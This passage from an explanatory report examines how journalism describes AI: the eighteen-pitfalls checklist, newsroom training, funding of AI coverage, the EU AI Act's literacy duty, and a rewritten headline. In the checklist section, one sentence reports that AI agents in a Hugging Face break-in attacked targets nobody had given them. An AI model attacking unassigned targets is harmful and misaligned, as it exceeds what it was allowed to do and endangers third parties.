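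News coverage may still have contributed, though its effect is difficult to separate from these causes. The break-ins mattered politically partly because people heard about them, mostly from the news. Without the coverage, the White House might have asked for less or waited until after the elections. The timing alone can't show whether the coverage had such an effect, as with the tweets from Congress that increased in the same weeks as articles in the New York Times.

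Records of how the meeting came about would be much better evidence. If the White House had invited the executives before September 8, Coxon's resignation and the stories about it could not have prompted the invitation. The resignation and stories might still have changed the text of the accord, which could be checked by comparing drafts. Emails in which officials cited particular stories would be better still, because they would show which claims had reached the government and whether the conditions attached to those claims had reached it too.

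How much the accord changed is also debatable. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, published five days before the signing, Bode (2026) wrote that "nothing changed" and that nobody was actually slowing down. He was right that Congress had passed no new AI law, and the accord did not change that because it is voluntary. But his claim that nobody was slowing down stopped being true four days later, on September 28, when OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns.

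## What would make explanations of AI more accurate

Reporters could explain AI more accurately by naming the system they are writing about, checking claims against a list of common mistakes, and disclosing who paid for their work. Schools and employers could teach people enough about AI to judge a story for themselves. Of these proposals, only teaching seems to have been tested in controlled trials.

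### Naming the system

In *The AI stories we tell*, Joanna Kao complains that journalists use "AI" as a catch-all term. Naming the system instead should reduce conflation and would add few words, since "fraud detection software" is only two words longer than "AI".

A system's technical name is often a poor way to describe it. "Convolutional neural network" means nothing to most readers, and most Americans in YouGov's survey didn't know what "LLM" stands for. Describing the system's input and output is probably clearer, as in "software that examines a chest X-ray and marks possible tumours".

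Nobody seems to have measured whether naming the kind of system, instead of just calling it "AI", changes what readers believe, but it would be easy to test. Brodeur and colleagues found that reading about AI that saves energy in buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. Researchers could repeat the experiment but replace "AI" with "heating-control software" for half the readers. If the original effect occurred because readers conflated the two systems, it should shrink or disappear in that half.

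### A checklist from before ChatGPT

Two Princeton computer scientists wrote a more detailed guide for reporters. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, sorted common mistakes into four groups. The list came out two months before ChatGPT, and some of it now needs revision:

| Group | Pitfalls | What to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with humans | Attributing agency to AI; pictures of humanoid robots; comparisons with human intelligence; comparisons with human skills | Agency and human skills |
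| Exaggerated, false or untestable claims | Hyperbole; comparisons with events such as the industrial revolution; unjustified predictions; false claims about progress; misreported studies; deep-sounding terms for banal actions | Predictions and deep-sounding terms |
| Uncritical use of interested sources | Treating company spokespeople and researchers as neutral; repeating publicity terms | Nothing |
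| Missing limitations | Not mentioning them; playing them down; presenting them as the view of "skeptics"; hiding human labour; performance figures without caveats; calling AI an inscrutable black box | The black box |

One of their main examples is a 2019 New York Times article about Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork. The article said that the software "teaches itself how to score", but the software compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had entered. The article also cited a study as evidence for machine learning, but the study never mentions machine learning. A reporter could have caught this mistake by searching the study for the term.

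The item on agency is now the most outdated. In it, Kapoor and Narayanan objected to describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, "or implying that they may soon be able to do so". A reporter who followed this rule in 2026 could not have accurately described the break-in at Hugging Face, where, according to Amodei, agents attacked targets nobody had given them. A better rule would be to report what the system did and what access it had, and to leave out motives nobody has observed.

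Kapoor and Narayanan also discouraged comparisons with human skills because AI tools "only work in a narrow range of settings". This is still true of a tumour detector, but a chatbot can both explain a lease and write a program. METR's time horizon depends on a comparison with human experts. Reporters can make such comparisons if they say which people did which task.

Kapoor and Narayanan quoted a 2021 New York Times article as an example of an unjustified prediction. It said that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational", which has since come true. They were right to ask for evidence, but an editor who cut the sentence because it had none would have removed a correct forecast. It would have been better to keep the prediction and say who made it and on what grounds.

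Their objection to deep-sounding terms applies to the mechanism but not always to the results. Predicting the next piece of text is fairly mundane, but proving the Riemann hypothesis, which djbinder says Anthropic's models helped do in November 2026, is not.

Kapoor and Narayanan's criticism of describing AI as a black box is partly right. They argued that developers must answer for a system's decisions even if its inner workings are obscure. But the developers of large language models often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, and reporters are accurate when they say so.

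The list also has no item on specifying which kind of AI a story is about, and none on understating AI, for example by presenting an old failure as current. The items on misreported studies and unexplained figures do apply to stories that understate AI as well as those that overstate it, so someone using the list carefully might have caught the problems with the 95% claim and the coverage of Apple's puzzles.

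Kapoor and Narayanan based the list on more than 50 stories from five outlets, according to the accompanying post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They don't report how they chose the stories or how often each pitfall occurred. Teachers have adopted the list, and *Reporting Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook for journalism educators, reprints it. No study seems to have tested whether reporters who use it make fewer mistakes.

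### Rules and training for reporters

Some newsroom rules on AI cover how reporters use it rather than how accurately they describe it. According to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*, when the Associated Press announced a licensing agreement with OpenAI, it also said that its staff could experiment with ChatGPT but would not use it to create publishable content.

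The same article found that reporters have no consistent standard for covering AI and disagree about how to do it. Jasmine Sun, a contributing writer at The Atlantic, thinks reporters should accept that AI executives believe their own forecasts, while the independent writer Ed Zitron stresses that companies have an incentive to mislead. An editor doesn't need to settle this argument, because an executive's motives don't determine whether a forecast is right, and the reporter has to look for evidence either way.

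Sun has also met technology reporters who have never used ChatGPT, and she says their descriptions of it are outdated because of this. Using current models should help reporters avoid understating what AI can do, but it may not help them explain how a chatbot works, since Searchlight's regular users understood that no better than anyone else.

Training journalists could make their explanations of AI more accurate. The Pulitzer Center's AI Spotlight Series teaches reporters and editors on any beat what AI is and how it works, and aims to avoid "both hype and unnecessary alarmism", according to Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*. The nonprofit Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a longer programme. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, with past hosts including CBS News and MIT Technology Review.

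Neither organisation seems to have published a measure of accuracy. The Pulitzer Center lists the effects of the stories it has funded, such as court rulings that cited them and Meta's removal of 14 Instagram profiles that contained AI-generated child abuse material. A court presumably checks some of the facts it relies on, so the rulings are weak evidence that the stories they cited were accurate. But the centre chooses experienced journalists for its fellowships, so the rulings aren't evidence that the training made the stories accurate.

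When a course has more qualified applicants than places, the organisers could select students by lottery. Some months later, they could give everyone in the lottery the same research paper and press release and ask each person to write a short news story. Coders who didn't know who had taken the course would then count the errors that overstate the result and those that understate it.

### Who pays for AI coverage

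Disclosure addresses hidden interests. It doesn't correct a false statement, but it gives readers a reason to check one.

Under a licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, for instance to train models or quote in a chatbot's answers. Many newsrooms have content-sharing partnerships with OpenAI, according to The Objective. Editors may be less critical of a company that helps pay their salaries. Publishers can also have an interest in harsh coverage. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over the use of its articles, so it may benefit if the public thinks of chatbots as built on other people's work.

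AI companies also give newsrooms money to use AI. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* that OpenAI has added $10 million to a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism. Half of it is credit for OpenAI's own products. The OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026), with community journalism as one of three priorities. It said recipients could choose any tool or none.

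Some of the money for reporting about AI comes from people who worry about its risks. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) describes the Tarbell Center as "close to the AI safety movement". The center plans to give newsrooms $10 million by the end of 2027, after committing about $400,000 in the previous four years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The first grants gave the US public broadcaster NPR $480,000 for a video podcast and $250,000 for a desk that covers power and influence.

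In 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its critics, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. According to Roush's *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (2025), OpenAI complained to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter and that the institute helped fund Tarbell. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that NBC had disclosed both facts. The complaint, as Roush quotes it, doesn't identify an error in the story.

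The institute is also a small donor to Tarbell. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a grant database entry, lists $150,000 from the institute, or 0.6% of the roughly $26 million Tarbell has received. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation with ties to the AI safety movement, gave 89%, so concerns about donors' influence apply mainly to it.

The Pulitzer Center says in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) that "Big Tech is capturing media through grantmaking" and promoting stories about extinction. Tarbell's critics think the opposite, that money from opponents of the big AI companies is biasing the coverage. Both sides infer the bias from the donor, but an analysis of the stories would be better evidence.

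Tarbell says it doesn't let donors influence its work and doesn't interfere in the newsrooms it funds. It names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* cites people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, who said that fellows answer to editors there. The *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, a publication that belongs to Tarbell, goes further than a general list of donors. It promises to disclose the relationship in any story that covers or interviews one of Transformer's funders, because that is where readers most need to know about it.

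These rules can stop a donor from changing a story, but they don't affect who gets the job. Tarbell said its ideal fellows for 2025–26 would be concerned about the risks of advanced AI. A reporter chosen partly for that concern may pick different subjects than a colleague would, even if no one interferes.

No study seems to have looked for an effect of these deals and grants on the accuracy of coverage. Researchers could count a newspaper's errors before and after it signed a licensing deal, then compare the change with that at similar newspapers that signed none. For grants, they could compare errors in fellows' stories with errors in colleagues' stories about the same events.

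### A legal duty to teach staff about AI

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that develop AI, or use it in their work, to ensure that their staff understood it well enough. This AI literacy duty took effect on February 2, 2025, but national authorities were not due to start enforcing it until August 3, 2026, according to Inside Privacy.

The EU weakened the duty one week before that date. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed that governments merely encourage AI literacy. law.co.il's *EU Advances Simplification of the AI Act* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament voted to keep an obligation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the resulting compromise, requires organisations to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff, but not to guarantee that any individual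 reaches a specific level. The stated reasons for the change include the burden on smaller companies. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. A story that says the EU has made AI training voluntary is describing the Commission's proposal rather than the law that passed.

*AI literacy*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the AI Act requires no standard course, certificate or AI officer. It recommends keeping records of the training's content, length and participants, because a lack of AI literacy could count as a breach of the duty of care if it leads to harm. It also recommends regular evaluation. But an attendance list can't show what anyone learned, and a company could satisfy the law with a course that leaves its staff believing that AI looks up its answers in a database. According to Data Protection Report (2025), the Act sets no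 specific fine for breaking the AI literacy rule, though countries may add their own.

The duty covers people who operate or use AI for an organisation, including contractors. A newspaper whose staff use a chatbot at work must therefore do something about their AI literacy, but has no such duty to its readers.

Nobody seems to have measured whether Article 4 has improved anyone's understanding. Because the duty began on the same day across the EU, researchers have no exempt EU companies to use as a comparison. A survey could compare similar workers in Germany and Britain, but any difference in their answers might predate 2025.

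### Does training work?

Controlled trials show that teaching people about AI can change how they respond to it, though not always for the better. In the Australian trial by Ayre and colleagues, an animation made people more selective about what they would ask ChatGPT, but in the Estonian experiment, a text mainly made students distrust its correct answers. A company that copies either approach should measure how often its staff accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Neither trial involved employees or tested people months later.

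Forrester concluded that workplace training was "apparently ineffective", because 80% of the executives it surveyed in 2024 had received formal training, yet most still gave wrong answers about generative AI. The figures do show that training often failed to prevent mistakes. In the survey, 82% wrongly believed that models are good at looking up facts. If the same people answered both questions, at least 62% of the sample, or more than three quarters of the trained executives, held this belief despite their training.

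But this doesn't show that the training had no effect, because Forrester gives no separate figures for untrained executives. If all the untrained executives held the mistaken belief, training could have reduced it by as much as 22 percentage points. If only a tenth of them did, every trained executive must have held it, and training would look harmful.

The training was also about how to use AI for work. A course on writing good prompts might have made people more productive without explaining how a model produces its answers. Any course that taught Forrester's answer on mathematics is now out of date on that point.

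### One headline, rewritten

Suppose a newspaper prints this invented story:

> **AI beats engineers at finding leaks**
>
> Artificial intelligence can now find leaking water pipes better than experienced engineers, a breakthrough that could save millions of litres a day.

Many readers might picture a chatbot, or a robot with a spade. They can't tell what the software did or who tested it. Suppose the reporter finds the missing facts in the press release from Tarnbeck, a fictional company, and rewrites the story:

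> **Software finds more pipe leaks than engineers in maker's own test**
>
> A program that analyses sound from water pipes identified 92 of 100 leaks in a March 2026 test, compared with 85 for engineers who heard the same recordings, according to Tarnbeck, which sells the program. It also raised 30 false alarms on 300 intact pipes, compared with 12 for the engineers.

The new version includes the system's name, the test conditions, the comparison, the date and the source's interest. It leaves out the mention of millions of litres because the test didn't measure water.

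The false alarms matter a great deal. A quarter of the pipes in the test were leaking, far more than a water company would expect in its network. If only one pipe in 100 leaked, the program would find 92 leaks among 10,000 pipes and raise 990 false alarms. About one alarm in 12 would be real, compared with about one in six for the engineers. A water company that dug up the road after every alarm might prefer the engineers.

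The more accurate version lengthens the headline from 6 words to 11 and the opening from 22 to 51, and a reader has to get through seven numbers. It would also probably get fewer clicks than "AI beats engineers". An editor could recover some of the appeal by moving the false alarms to the second paragraph, but people who stop after the first would then miss the program's main weakness.

A news site could measure how much appeal the accurate version loses by showing each version to a random half of its readers and comparing clicks. It could also ask both groups whether the program is a chatbot and who ran the test, to find out whether readers learned anything from the extra words.

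The same details would also correct a story that understated the program's performance. "AI raises more than twice as many false alarms as engineers" is true of Tarnbeck's test, but it leaves out that the program found more leaks.
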